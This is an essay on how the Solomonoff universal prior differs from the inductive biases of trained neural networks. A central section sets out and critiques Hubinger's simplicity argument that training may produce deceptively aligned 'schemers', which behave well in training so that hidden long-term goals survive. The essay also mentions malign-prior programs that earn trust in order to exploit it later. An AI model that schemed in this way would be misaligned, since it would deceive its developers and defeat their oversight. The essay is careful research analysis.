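# How the Universal Prior over Programs Differs from the Priors of Trained Neural Networks

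## The universal prior and its use in arguments about learned goals

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, assigns every finite string of symbols a probability based on the computer programs that would print it. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so short programs count for more than long ones. No computer can calculate these probabilities exactly. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published the idea in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous around 1970.

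Neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, learn differently. A network is a fixed arrangement of simple units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. Nobody writes a prior into the network, but any trained network generalizes beyond its data in some ways and not others. Some writers on AI safety describe that tendency as if it were the universal prior or something close to it. They then argue that training tends to produce AIs with simple goals, and that the simplest goals that earn a high reward are not the ones the developers intended. How much of this argument holds depends on how closely the network's tendency resembles the universal prior.

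### Programs as hypotheses

Every learner needs some preference among hypotheses. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an unknown function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. A learner has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions agree with those observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0, but a cubic polynomial modulo 19 passes through the same three points and gives f(0) = 9. Both functions fit the data equally well. Whatever makes a learner choose the straight line is its inductive bias. The learner cannot get that bias from experience alone, because guessing which biases will keep working is another problem of the same form.

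Solomonoff's proposal was to prefer what has a short program. The definition needs a universal machine, meaning a computer U that can imitate any other computer once it has read a suitable interpreter. Programs for U are strings of bits. In the notation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), with |p| for the length of program p in bits, the prior probability of a string x is

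M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x.

A program that only adds idle bits to a shorter successful program does not count separately. Ebtekar and colleagues use an equivalent definition, in which U's program is an endless tape of coin flips and M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program of n bits appears at the start of such a tape with probability 2^−n, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next bit after 0101, an example from Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), one divides M(01010) by M(01011), which gives the odds of a 0 against a 1.

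The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string x, or of a function f, is the length of the shortest program that prints x or computes f. Vitányi's *A General System for Machine Learning* describes it as a side product of Solomonoff's work on induction. The shortest program alone contributes 2^−K to the sum, and the total is typically a little larger. Changing U changes K by at most a constant, but that constant can be large.

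Suppose one string of 1,000 bits is 01 repeated five hundred times, and another records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. If a program that prints 01 forever takes 30 bits on some machine (an illustrative figure), M gives the first string a probability of at least 2^−30, or about one in a billion. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the second string will print it, because there are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, and they can print fewer than one in 1,024 of the 2^1000 possible strings. The second string can still be printed by a program that contains all of it and copies it out, which takes slightly more than 1,000 bits and has a weight below 10^−301. A fair coin would produce either string with the same probability, but under M the repeating one is more likely by a factor of roughly 2^970.

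M's next prediction depends on the other programs that fit the data. One such program prints 01 five hundred times, matching the data so far, and then switches to all 1s. It must contain instructions for switching and the number 500, which takes 17 bits in a standard code. Those 17 bits alone make its weight about 131,000 times smaller than that of the program that keeps printing 01, so M puts most of its probability on the next bit being 0.

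### Dominance and its price

Theorists prize M for a guarantee about its errors. The usual measure is log loss: at each step a predictor pays −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came. Summed over a string x, this equals −log2 of the probability it gave to the whole string. Now mix a list of predictors ν1, ν2, ν3 and so on, with positive weights that add up to no more than 1:

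ξ(x) = w1·ν1(x) + w2·ν2(x) + w3·ν3(x) + …

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so ξ(x) ≥ wi·νi(x) for every string x. Mathematicians express this by saying that ξ dominates νi. The bound on the extra loss follows in one line:

loss of ξ − loss of νi = log(νi(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ log(νi(x) / (wi·νi(x))) = −log wi.

M is a mixture of this kind that includes every computable predictor. If a predictor's program has n bits, its weight is 2^−n and M loses at most n bits more than that predictor does, however long the data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a form of this result directly from program length. On the repeating string, the 30-bit program loses nothing, so M loses at most 30 bits in total, whether the string has a thousand symbols or a million. A predictor that always assigns each symbol a probability of one half loses 1,000 bits on the first thousand symbols.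 *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar result for squared error, with a total expected error of order K(μ) in every computable environment μ, however long prediction continues.

Other predictors can still beat M on particular strings. For example, a predictor that always expects zeros will beat it on a string of zeros. The proof also doesn't depend on simplicity, since any positive weights would work. The choice of 2^−n determines which hypotheses get a small bound and which get a large one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that dominance explains M's success and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

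Because M dominates every computable predictor, it cannot be computable. Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, since a program can run the predictor and pick the bit, and the predictor incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step. A trained network is a computable predictor, so some computable sequence has this effect on it. Networks therefore cannot share Solomonoff induction's guarantee, though they may share its preference for things with short descriptions.

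### What the prior of a neural network could be

An engineer who trains a neural network does not write down a prior before seeing the data, as a statistician using Bayes's rule does, so "the prior of a neural network" has to refer to something that an observer reconstructs afterwards. It can refer to three different things, and much of the dispute depends on which one is meant.

One is the distribution over functions that random weights give. When all the weights are drawn at random, as engineers do before training, the network computes some functions far more often than others, and these probabilities make up the network prior. It is the closest analogue of M, with random weights in place of random programs. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with the researcher Lucius Bushnaq, explains the analogy in terms of volume: a simple function has exponentially more equivalent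 settings of the weights than a complicated one, just as a simple hypothesis has exponentially more equivalent programs. Sterkenburg discusses measurements by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who found that for small networks these probabilities track 2^(−L), where L is the function's compressed length under a common compression method. He thinks the finding may be significant, but he does not think it points to Solomonoff, because a preference that matches one compressor is one particular bias among many.

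A second candidate is the function that minimises a regularised objective. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights to the measure of error and train the network to minimise the sum. The penalty acts as a prior, because minimising the sum is equivalent to maximising the fit multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the weights grow. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result by Jacot (2026) that, under certain assumptions, relates one measure of weight size to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function. They add that it is not yet clear whether practical training methods minimise that measure.

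The third is the training distribution over outcomes, which is how often each function results when the whole training procedure is repeated many times with different random seeds. This is the distribution that bears on what a deployed AI will do. It depends on the random initial weights and any penalty, but also on the order of the data, the step size and when the engineers stop training.

These three can differ. A function might fill a large share of weight space in a region that training never enters. Another might exactly minimize error plus penalty but take more training steps to reach than anyone will run. Evidence about one of the three therefore does not automatically count as evidence about another, which matters when interpreting the more ambitious theoretical claims. In *Proof idea* (2025), Bushnaq sketches an argument that Bayesian learning with recurrent networks is equivalent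 to Solomonoff induction over programs of bounded length, running time and memory, and that ordinary training is an approximation of it that takes less compute. In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Bushnaq derives a limit on prediction error for Bayesian learning that holds even for data unlike the training data. Ordinary training instead starts from one setting of the weights and adjusts it, so applying the limit to ordinary training depends on how good the approximation is.

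Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that the strongest AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but they leave open whether networks favour all short programs and what that would mean for practical training. Sterkenburg objects that this description is too easy to satisfy, because any computable learning method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and finite limits. The claim is informative only if someone specifies the machine and how close the approximation is.

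### The simplicity argument

The best-known application to goals is the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022). Hubinger imagines training tasks so varied and demanding that only a system that fully understands what its developers want can do well on them. He considers three kinds of system that could. The first has the developers' objective as its own goal. The second has a goal that amounts to finding out what certain people want and doing it. The third has some other long-term goal, and behaves as its developers wish during training so that this goal survives and the system can pursue it later. Hubinger calls the third kind deceptively aligned. Carlsmith (2023) calls it a "schemer" in *Scheming AIs*, a report on the same possibility.

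Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. All three kinds of system behave alike in training, so inductive bias decides which of them training produces.
2. Training depends little on the path it takes. Similar runs end at much the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data.
3. "Simple" refers to the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in the weights, and shorter algorithms are correspondingly more probable. *(This premise borrows from the universal prior.)*
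4. Every candidate consists of a model of the world, a procedure for finding good actions and an objective. All of them need the same world model and the same procedure, so they differ in length only by their objectives.
5. The intended objective of a complex task takes many bits to specify. A deceptive system can have any long-term goal at all, including the shortest.
6. The shortest algorithm of each kind is a fair stand-in for all the algorithms of that kind.

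It follows that training will usually produce the deceptive kind, at least when the intended objective is complex enough.

Hubinger treats the second premise as unsettled. He cites an earlier study by Mingard and colleagues in its favour, which found that gradient descent (the standard training method, which reduces error in many small steps) reaches a given solution about as often as randomly sampling weights and keeping only the samples that fit the data. He also cites evidence against it from repeated fine-tunings of the language model BERT on identical data, some of which generalised quite differently from others. He leans slightly toward low path dependence, but makes a separate case for deception under high path dependence, in which the length of the goal matters little.

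The third premise ranks candidate goals by length and also determines how much more probable a shorter one is. If each bit halves the weight, a goal that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely, other things being equal. Hubinger uses this scale when he asks how many "bits underwater" alignment is. Ten might be manageable with something as modest as combining several models, while ten thousand could mean rebuilding the whole training process. Without the universal prior's weighting, a shorter goal may still be more likely, but nobody can say by how much. The sixth premise relies on the same weighting, because a single shortest program can represent its class only if the weight of longer programs falls rapidly. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Hubinger derived the prior by treating each bit on a universal machine's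 tape as equally likely to be 0 or 1, and called it a reasonable first approximation. Belrose answered that deep learning does not approximate Solomonoff induction in any meaningful sense.

M also ignores how long a program takes to run, whereas Hubinger considers it. A deceptive system has to work out from its own goal that it should behave as its developers want, so it needs more computation than a system that shares its developers' goals. Hubinger grants that a bias toward speed would count against deception, but he expects that bias to be weak. In the experiment he shows, networks only just large enough to fit their training data generalised worst. He takes this as evidence that patterns in the real world have descriptions that are short rather than fast to compute.

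### Which simplicity?

Carlsmith complains that discussions of this subject are often vague about what "simplicity" means, and he separates several senses. Re-writing simplicity, Hubinger's notion, measures how short the program is when a network's algorithm is rewritten in a language such as Python. It is close to Kolmogorov complexity and likewise depends on the choice of language. Parameter simplicity measures how few of the network's parameters the algorithm occupies. Carlsmith mostly prefers this version because it requires no arbitrary choice of language and because parameters are limited during training, so those that a goal does not use are free for other work that earns reward.

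That supports the third premise without relying on Solomonoff's prior, but less strongly than the prior would. A few spare parameters in a very large network may add almost nothing to reward, and there is no rule that a goal becomes twice as probable with each parameter saved.

Carlsmith also warns against what he calls trivial simplicity, where "simpler" means only "more probable beforehand". If anyone in a town might be a murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because more suspects fit. In this sense, the statement that training favours simple goals is true by definition and predicts nothing. Belrose and Pope make much the same objection. The mistake is easy to make because every probability distribution can be expressed as a preference for short descriptions. If likely outcomes get short codes and unlikely ones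 get long codes, the most probable outcome is automatically the "simplest". A claim about simple goals is meaningful only if someone has fixed the measure of simplicity before looking at what training favours.

Carlsmith also doubts the fourth and fifth premises. On the fourth, he points out that a schemer has to work out when to cooperate and when to defect, and the machinery for that may itself take up parameters. On the fifth, he accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals but suspects that the difference in simplicity is very small once a system has a good model of the world. He adds that if training selected hard for short goals and the path training took did not matter, one should expect a system with the shortest long-term goal available, such as maximising hydrogen, even if all its training had been about gold coins. He is sceptical of this prediction, and most accounts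 of scheming assume goals with some connection to the training tasks.

A further point of his, which he leaves to a footnote, seems to me-free inspection the most damaging of all.

A bias toward simplicity helps a learner predict because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Goals have no such pattern to match, unless there are true goals for a system to discover. If there are none, the usual explanation of why training favours simple functions gives no reason to expect simple goals in particular.

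The argument remains in use. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, list simplicity among the background considerations that affect which motivations an AI ends up with, along with speed and the number of possible long-term goals. They note that people making such arguments have usually measured the simplicity of the goal alone, but training acts on the whole configuration of weights that makes a system pursue that goal.

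### Where program induction and deep learning could part

The universal prior differs from the prior of a trained network in several ways. Program length depends on the choice of reference machine, and the program that translates from one machine to another could be longer than any difference in length between the programs for two goals. The universal prior covers programs that run for any length of time, whereas a network of fixed size is a circuit that does the same amount of computation on every input. Random weights may be more likely to produce functions other than those with short programs, and a penalty on large weights may or may not amount to a penalty on long programs. Gradient descent starts at a particular point, moves in small steps and stops early. Some functions have very short programs but can't be learned in any feasible training run.

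The predictors also differ in form. Solomonoff induction averages the forecasts of every program that fits the data, and its guarantee applies to that average, while a company typically deploys a single network. Xu argues that some short programs in the universal prior simulate whole worlds whose inhabitants would predict accurately for a while in order to exploit the trust later. Whether a small circuit or a trained network could contain anything comparable is an open question. Finally, if a network already models the world in detail and needs only a few more bits to specify one goal than another, simplicity gives little reason to expect one goal over the other, even if training follows the universal prior exactly.

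## The choice of reference machine and the size of its constant

Infinitely many universal machines could serve as the reference machine, and each gives its own program lengths. Defenders of the universal prior usually answer that a theorem limits how much these lengths can differ between any two machines. For goals, the size of that limit is what matters.

### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines, and write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x on each. Then there is a number c, the invariance constant, such that for every string x

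|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Because U is universal, some string v works as an interpreter for V. When U reads v followed by a program p, it prints whatever V would print from p alone. Putting v in front of the shortest program for x on V therefore gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|. V is universal too, so it has an interpreter u for U, and K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |u|. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, then |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x, because neither interpreter depends on x.

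For long strings the constant hardly matters. If c is 1,000 bits and the string has a million symbols, the two machines differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol, and this difference shrinks as the string grows. Theorists who care only about such limits usually leave the machine out of the notation, which *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) describes as common practice. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) does the same in its work on transformers, the network design behind current language models, because its arguments require only inequalities that hold up to a constant.

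### Two goals, thirty bits apart

A goal is a single object of fixed size, so the constant can't be made negligible by letting the length grow. Suppose, for illustration, that goal A takes 2,000 bits on U and goal B takes 2,030. The universal prior for U then favours A by 2^30, or about a billion to one. If the constant is 1,000 bits, A could take 2,040 bits on V and B only 2,010, which would favour B by about a billion to one even though neither length changed by more than 40 bits. The two machines are certain to favour the same goal only if the gap on one of them is more than 2,000 bits, twice the constant.

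Such a V is easy to build, and its constant can be far below 1,000. Let b be the first 60 bits of B's shortest program on U. V reads one bit of its input. If that bit is 0, V runs the rest of the input on U. If it is 1, V puts b in front of the rest and runs that on U. No string's shortest program is more than one bit longer on V than on U. But B now takes 1 + 2,030 − 60 = 1,971 bits, while A takes 2,001, unless A also has a fairly short program that begins with b. B's shortest program is therefore 30 bits shorter than A's on V, though it was 30 bits longer on U. An interpreter for V on U has to contain the 60 bits of b and a few instructions, so on a compact machine a constant of perhaps a hundred bits is enough to reverse the odds.

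Sterkenburg explains that the invariance theorem still allows a given string to have very different complexities on two universal machines. If we fix the machines and let the string grow, the difference between its complexities per symbol goes to zero. But if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, its complexities can differ by any amount, and the probabilities that the two priors assign to it can differ by any factor. Choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in a mixture of predictors. So saying that training follows "the" universal prior, without specifying a machine, doesn't determine which of two goals training favours.

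The same problem arises for any working procedure that selects the simplest model. *Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026) proves a version of the invariance theorem for such selections, but adds that the constant does not make a choice from finite data canonical. To be runnable, a selection rule must still fix a machine, or at least a computable code.

### How long real interpreters are

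The obvious objection is that V is contrived, and that sensible machines have short interpreters for one another. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of the theory, thought so. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) quotes his view that any choice of machine is somewhat arbitrary, but that reasonable choices should give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

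*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) presented a very compact language based on the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function. Tromp's later page, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives a universal machine for the language that takes 232 bits when written in the language itself. A 167-bit program generates the prime numbers, and a 55-bit program prints 65,536 ones, which the compression program gzip needs 344 bits to encode.

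Tromp also wrote an interpreter for Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight commands, in a byte-based variant of his own language. The interpreter is 829 bits long, so an object's shortest description in Tromp's variant is at most 829 bits longer than its shortest description in Brainfuck. He leaves the interpreter for the opposite direction as an exercise, so there is no figure for the constant in that direction. An interpreter's length also depends on the language it is written in. Tromp's entry in the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, implements the 232-bit universal machine in 650 bytes of C, or 5,200 bits.

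Kolmogorov's guess of a few hundred bits looks about right for compact languages. A constant of that size is negligible beside the text of a long novel, which takes millions of bits even after compression, but it is much larger than a 30-bit difference between goals. On Hubinger's scale of "bits underwater", a change of machine could easily erase a deficit of ten bits and would probably not erase one of ten thousand. Claims about very large gaps therefore hold for any reasonable choice of language. The constant is also a worst case, and two ordinary programming languages may well rank a particular pair of goals the same way, but someone would have to check because the theorem does not guarantee it.

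Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* tries to find a natural reference machine by letting universal computers emulate one another at random. A random walk starts at one computer, chooses each input bit by coin flip, and moves to whichever computer the input makes the current one emulate. Computers that others emulate easily should get more visits, so the long-run share of visits could measure how natural each computer is. However, some computers mostly emulate slightly altered copies of themselves, so the walk has no stationary distribution and can't provide this measure.

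Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider a more modest rule that accepts only machines with short interpreters to and from an agreed reference machine. They point out that the reference machine would still have to be chosen. The rule would also have to be very strict to exclude the V above, whose interpreters are about a hundred bits long in one direction and one bit in the other.

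### Whether more data removes the difference

Another defence accepts that different machines give different predictions at first and relies on evidence to bring them together. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a string of ten zeros. On a "natural" machine, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a machine he calls "gruesome", the second program is shorter, and the prior may predict a one. But any program for one machine also runs on the other if an interpreter of fixed length is added, so neither prior rules out anything that the other allows. A standard theorem of Bayesian statistics then implies that their predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate.

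Convergent predictions don't help to rank goals that fit the data equally well. Let w_A and w_B be the prior weights of two hypotheses, and ν_A(x) and ν_B(x) the probabilities they give to the data x. After the data arrive, the odds between them are

(w_A · ν_A(x)) / (w_B · ν_B(x)).

If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, the odds stay at w_A / w_B however long x becomes. The simplicity argument starts from this situation, since its three kinds of system behave alike in training. If the odds are a billion to one for A on U and a billion to one for B on V, more training data won't change them, even though the two priors can agree about every training example.

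Neth's own objection is that defenders of the universal prior cannot have both guaranteed convergence and a predictor that somebody can run. Because nobody can compute the universal prior, they propose approximations, such as stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. By Putnam's diagonal argument, any computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart that a prior in this position must give positive probability to polarisation, in which the same evidence drives the two priors towards maximal disagreement.

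Requiring all approximations to rule out the same sequences would build in assumptions about the world beyond its being computable, which Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. Neth also considers someone who holds the true universal prior and uses approximations only to report it, but he doubts that a physical agent can hold an incomputable prior. A trained network is computable, so no general theorem ensures that two networks with different built-in preferences will come to agree.

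Sterkenburg objects that every computable learner counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. For any learner, however poor, we can design a universal machine that emulates only this learner within chosen limits on time and program length, and emulates everything else beyond them. The learner is then a finite approximation of the universal prior for that machine. Sterkenburg accepts that approximations improve as the limits grow, but any actual system runs at some finite limit, where the choice of machine can account for everything it does. He adds that arguments for a preferred machine look very much like arguments for particular inductive biases. I think he is right about this, and that the bias should then be stated and tested directly.

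### Universal priors that mislead an agent

The choice of machine matters more for a system that acts than for one that only predicts. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, uses a universal prior over possible environments and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Changing the machine changes the bound on a predictor's number of errors only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

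Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". It is built from any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and a small number ε, say 0.001. An environment called "hell" behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The prior assigns hell a weight of 1/2 and an ordinary universal mixture a weight of ε/2. This is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps some positive weight. While the agent follows π, hell and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so experience never changes the odds between them. The agent remains about 99.9% confident that deviating leads to zero reward forever. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, any other action has an expected value below 0.001. The agent therefore follows π as long as the expected value of following π is higher than that.

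Requiring short interpreters does little to rule out the dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter calculate that the ordinary machine needs an interpreter of at most −log2 ε bits on the dogmatic one, which is 10 bits for ε = 0.001. The interpreter in the other direction is roughly as long as a universal machine's own description plus the descriptions of the policy π and of ε, and a policy of doing nothing has a very short description. Their other example, the "indifference prior", makes all actions look equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. It is easier to dismiss, since they call its machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

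Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration: the agent never tries the actions that would correct its prior. An added exploration rule can fix this, though it may require the agent to take actions it expects to greatly reduce its reward. In the forum discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a commenter suggests a supervised learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's choices until it has learned that it is not in hell. The remedy works because the forced actions lead to observations that the two hypotheses predict differently. For learned goals, the counterpart would be training situations in which an aligned system and a deceptive one behave differently. The simplicity argument assumes that training contains no such situations.

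### Putting background knowledge on a second tape

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on a language, and they offer the most developed way of handling that dependence. They give the universal machine U a second input tape, called an oracle, containing a string q that stands for everything the learner already has access to, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. M^q is the universal prior for a machine that can look things up in q. If q contains an interpreter for a more suitable language, a program can give the interpreter's address instead of its full text. Ebtekar and colleagues call the machine together with q an "information vantage point", and they use the term "accessibility" instead of "simplicity". For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who has memorised the play needs only its title to recall it.

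Their main theorem compares M^q with a rival predictor μ_p, whose code is p. They first define how much p reveals about the data x to someone who already has q:

MI^q(p : x) = log2 ( M^{p,q}(x) / M^q(x) ),

where M^{p,q} is the same predictor with access to both strings. The theorem bounds the regret, meaning the extra log loss of M^q compared with its rival:

loss of M^q − loss of μ_p ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant that depends only on U.

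The proof has three steps:

1. The difference in log loss equals log2(μ_p(x) / M^q(x)), by the definition of log loss.
2. A machine that has p on its oracle tape can run p with a fixed set of instructions. So M^p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x), and replacing μ_p by M^p costs only a constant.
3. A machine that has both p and q can ignore q, so M^{p,q}(x) is at least a fixed fraction of M^p(x). Replacing M^p by M^{p,q} costs another constant and leaves MI^q(p : x).

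This improves on a bound that counts the whole length of the rival's code. If that code is long only because it includes a billion random bits unrelated to the data, it contains almost no information about x, so the rival can outperform M^q by very little at most. A rival with much of x built into its code can outperform M^q by a lot. In a companion theorem, Ebtekar and colleagues show that a short procedure working from q cannot be expected to produce such a rival, even with the help of random numbers, because the expected information about x in its output is at most the procedure's length plus a constant.

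The oracle also makes rankings depend less on the choice of machine. Suppose q contains interpreters for both U and V, each at an address that takes 20 bits. With access to q, any length on U differs from the length on V by little more than 20 bits, whereas without it the difference could be 1,000. If one goal is 100 bits shorter than another on U, it is then also shorter on V, though a 30-bit difference might still be reversed. The oracle doesn't reduce the gap in this way for a rigged machine that nobody has written down, because that machine's interpreter isn't in q.

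The ranking of goals depends on q. If q contains a full account of what the developers want, a program can point to the intended goal in a few bits. Without that account, the program has to describe the goal in full, and some cruder goal may have a shorter description. The theorem from Ebtekar and colleagues holds for every q, so it doesn't determine which q describes a particular AI. It also concerns only losses on the data. Two systems that behave identically in training have identical losses there, and the bound holds whichever of them M^q ranks higher. The theorem gives a strong guarantee about prediction, but it yields no ranking of goals until someone specifies q.

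### What takes the machine's place in deep learning

For an untrained network, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the vantage point q may consist of common computing primitives. For a network that has already had general training, q could include the training data or the resulting weights. Engineers have settled these things by the time training starts, so a given training setup has definite inductive biases, even if we don't yet know them. The arbitrariness that troubles philosophers is therefore less of a problem here.

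The closest counterpart of U in a neural network is the architecture, which determines what function each setting of the weights computes, much as U determines what each program prints. For example, an architecture that applies the same weights at every position in an image needs few parameters to detect an edge anywhere. In a language model, the tokeniser also matters because it cuts text into chunks before the network receives it. A spelling rule that is short when stated in letters may therefore require the network to learn how thousands of chunks are spelled.

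The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, has no counterpart in U. It affects only which weight settings training reaches, not the function each setting computes. A different optimiser can therefore change the distribution over training outcomes without changing the network prior. During general training, the data are the evidence that the network must fit. In later training, whatever the network has retained from those data works like q, so a goal built from familiar concepts may need only a small change to the weights.

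A ranking of algorithms by program length may not hold for a neural network. Hubinger ranks algorithms by their length in a language such as Python, but training acts on weights in a particular architecture. To infer from the Python ranking which of two algorithms training is more likely to produce, we would need a bound on how much translation can change their relative lengths, and the difference between their Python lengths would have to exceed it. The invariance theorem provides such a bound only for machines that can run interpreters for each other, and a network of fixed size is not a universal machine.

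## Fixed-size networks as bounded circuits

A universal machine can loop for as long and use as much memory as a program needs, but a neural network has a fixed limit on both when it produces a single output. The network can therefore compute far fewer functions than programs in general can, and any preference for short programs has to work differently inside it.

### One pass through a network

A transformer reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Engineers call one run from input to prediction a forward pass:

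1. The network looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token.
2. The first layer lets positions exchange information. It adds to each vector a weighted average of information from other positions, an operation known as attention.
3. The same layer multiplies each vector by a matrix of trained weights, applies a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix.
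4. Every later layer does the same with weights of its own.
5. A last matrix turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

Each addition or multiplication in the network acts on numbers with a fixed number of bits, so a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can carry it out. These circuits join into one large circuit without loops. Engineers choose the number of layers before training starts. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, put the leading models at around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. An easy question and a hard question of the same length take the same number of steps. A program, by contrast, can repeat a step until a condition holds, and no general method can tell whether a given program will ever stop.

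### Counting what a network can express

A network with P parameters of b bits each has 2^(bP) possible settings. Each setting computes one function, so the network can express at most 2^(bP) functions, and fewer if several settings compute the same one.

Even a very large network can compute only a tiny fraction of the yes-or-no functions on short inputs. An input of 44 bits is shorter than six characters of ordinary text, but there are 2^44, or about 17.6 trillion, such inputs, and so about 2^(17.6 trillion) ways to assign a yes or no to all of them. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 trillion) settings, so it can compute fewer than one in 2^(1.5 trillion) of these functions.

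Almost all the missing functions are patternless tables that would be of no use to a learner, but some have short programs. For example, a program could run through every weight setting of this network, record each setting's answers to all the 44-bit inputs, and then output the first possible table of answers that no setting produced. This program is short because it needs only a description of the architecture and a few instructions. It would take far too long to run in practice, but the universal prior ignores running time and gives its function a weight of at least 2^−K. The network prior gives the same function a probability of zero, because no setting of the weights computes it.

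Any function that a small network computes also has a short program. Listing the network's P weights at b bits each and adding code for the forward pass gives a program of at most about bP bits.

### What constant depth rules out

Complexity theorists study how the resources needed for a task grow with the input length n. The class TC0 contains the tasks that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. These circuits may include threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1.

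Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer's forward pass stays within TC0 if its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The part of a layer that involves the whole input is essentially a sum over n positions. Threshold gates can add n numbers in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers also has constant depth. The circuits are also uniform: one small procedure can construct the circuit for any n. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond anything practical. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the restriction results from the same parallelism that lets engineers train transformers at huge scale. Any other architecture with this advantage will probably have similar limits.

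Constant-depth threshold circuits, which define the class TC0, probably cannot keep track of five cups on a table as someone repeatedly rearranges them. A program can do this in a few lines by storing the current order and applying each rearrangement in turn. The task is among the hardest in the class NC1, where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, and most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) lists problems of this kind among the natural candidates for showing that the classes differ. TC0 circuits can track four cups because the rearrangements have a simpler algebraic structure.

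The exclusion applies to lists of unlimited length, so it constrains a particular network less than it seems to. A circuit can combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing a list of 1,024 in ten rounds. If each round took three layers, a 100-layer network would have room for 33 rounds. That is enough for more than eight billion rearrangements, which is more than fit in any context window, the text a model can read at once.

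However, the network would need a separate copy of the combining rule in the layers for each round, whereas a program contains the rule once and applies it in a loop. A function with a very short program can therefore require many weights.

For a different task, a limit on transformers can be proved without relying on a conjecture. Two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false, and the first player wins if the whole formula comes out true. The task is to decide whether the first player has a winning strategy. A short program can do this by trying both values of every variable in turn. Theorists have proved that no method whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the formula's length can do it for all formulas. Uniform TC0 circuits can be simulated within that much memory, so no transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal describe can solve the problem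 at every length in one pass.

### The conjectures in late 2026

The separation of TC0 from NC1 still appears to be open. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) calls it widely believed but unproven. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) calls proving super-polynomial lower bounds against general TC0 circuits a central open problem. It also shows that, under its assumptions, even a weak result that deeper networks compute more yes-or-no functions would prove such a lower bound, so network theorists cannot easily avoid the problem.

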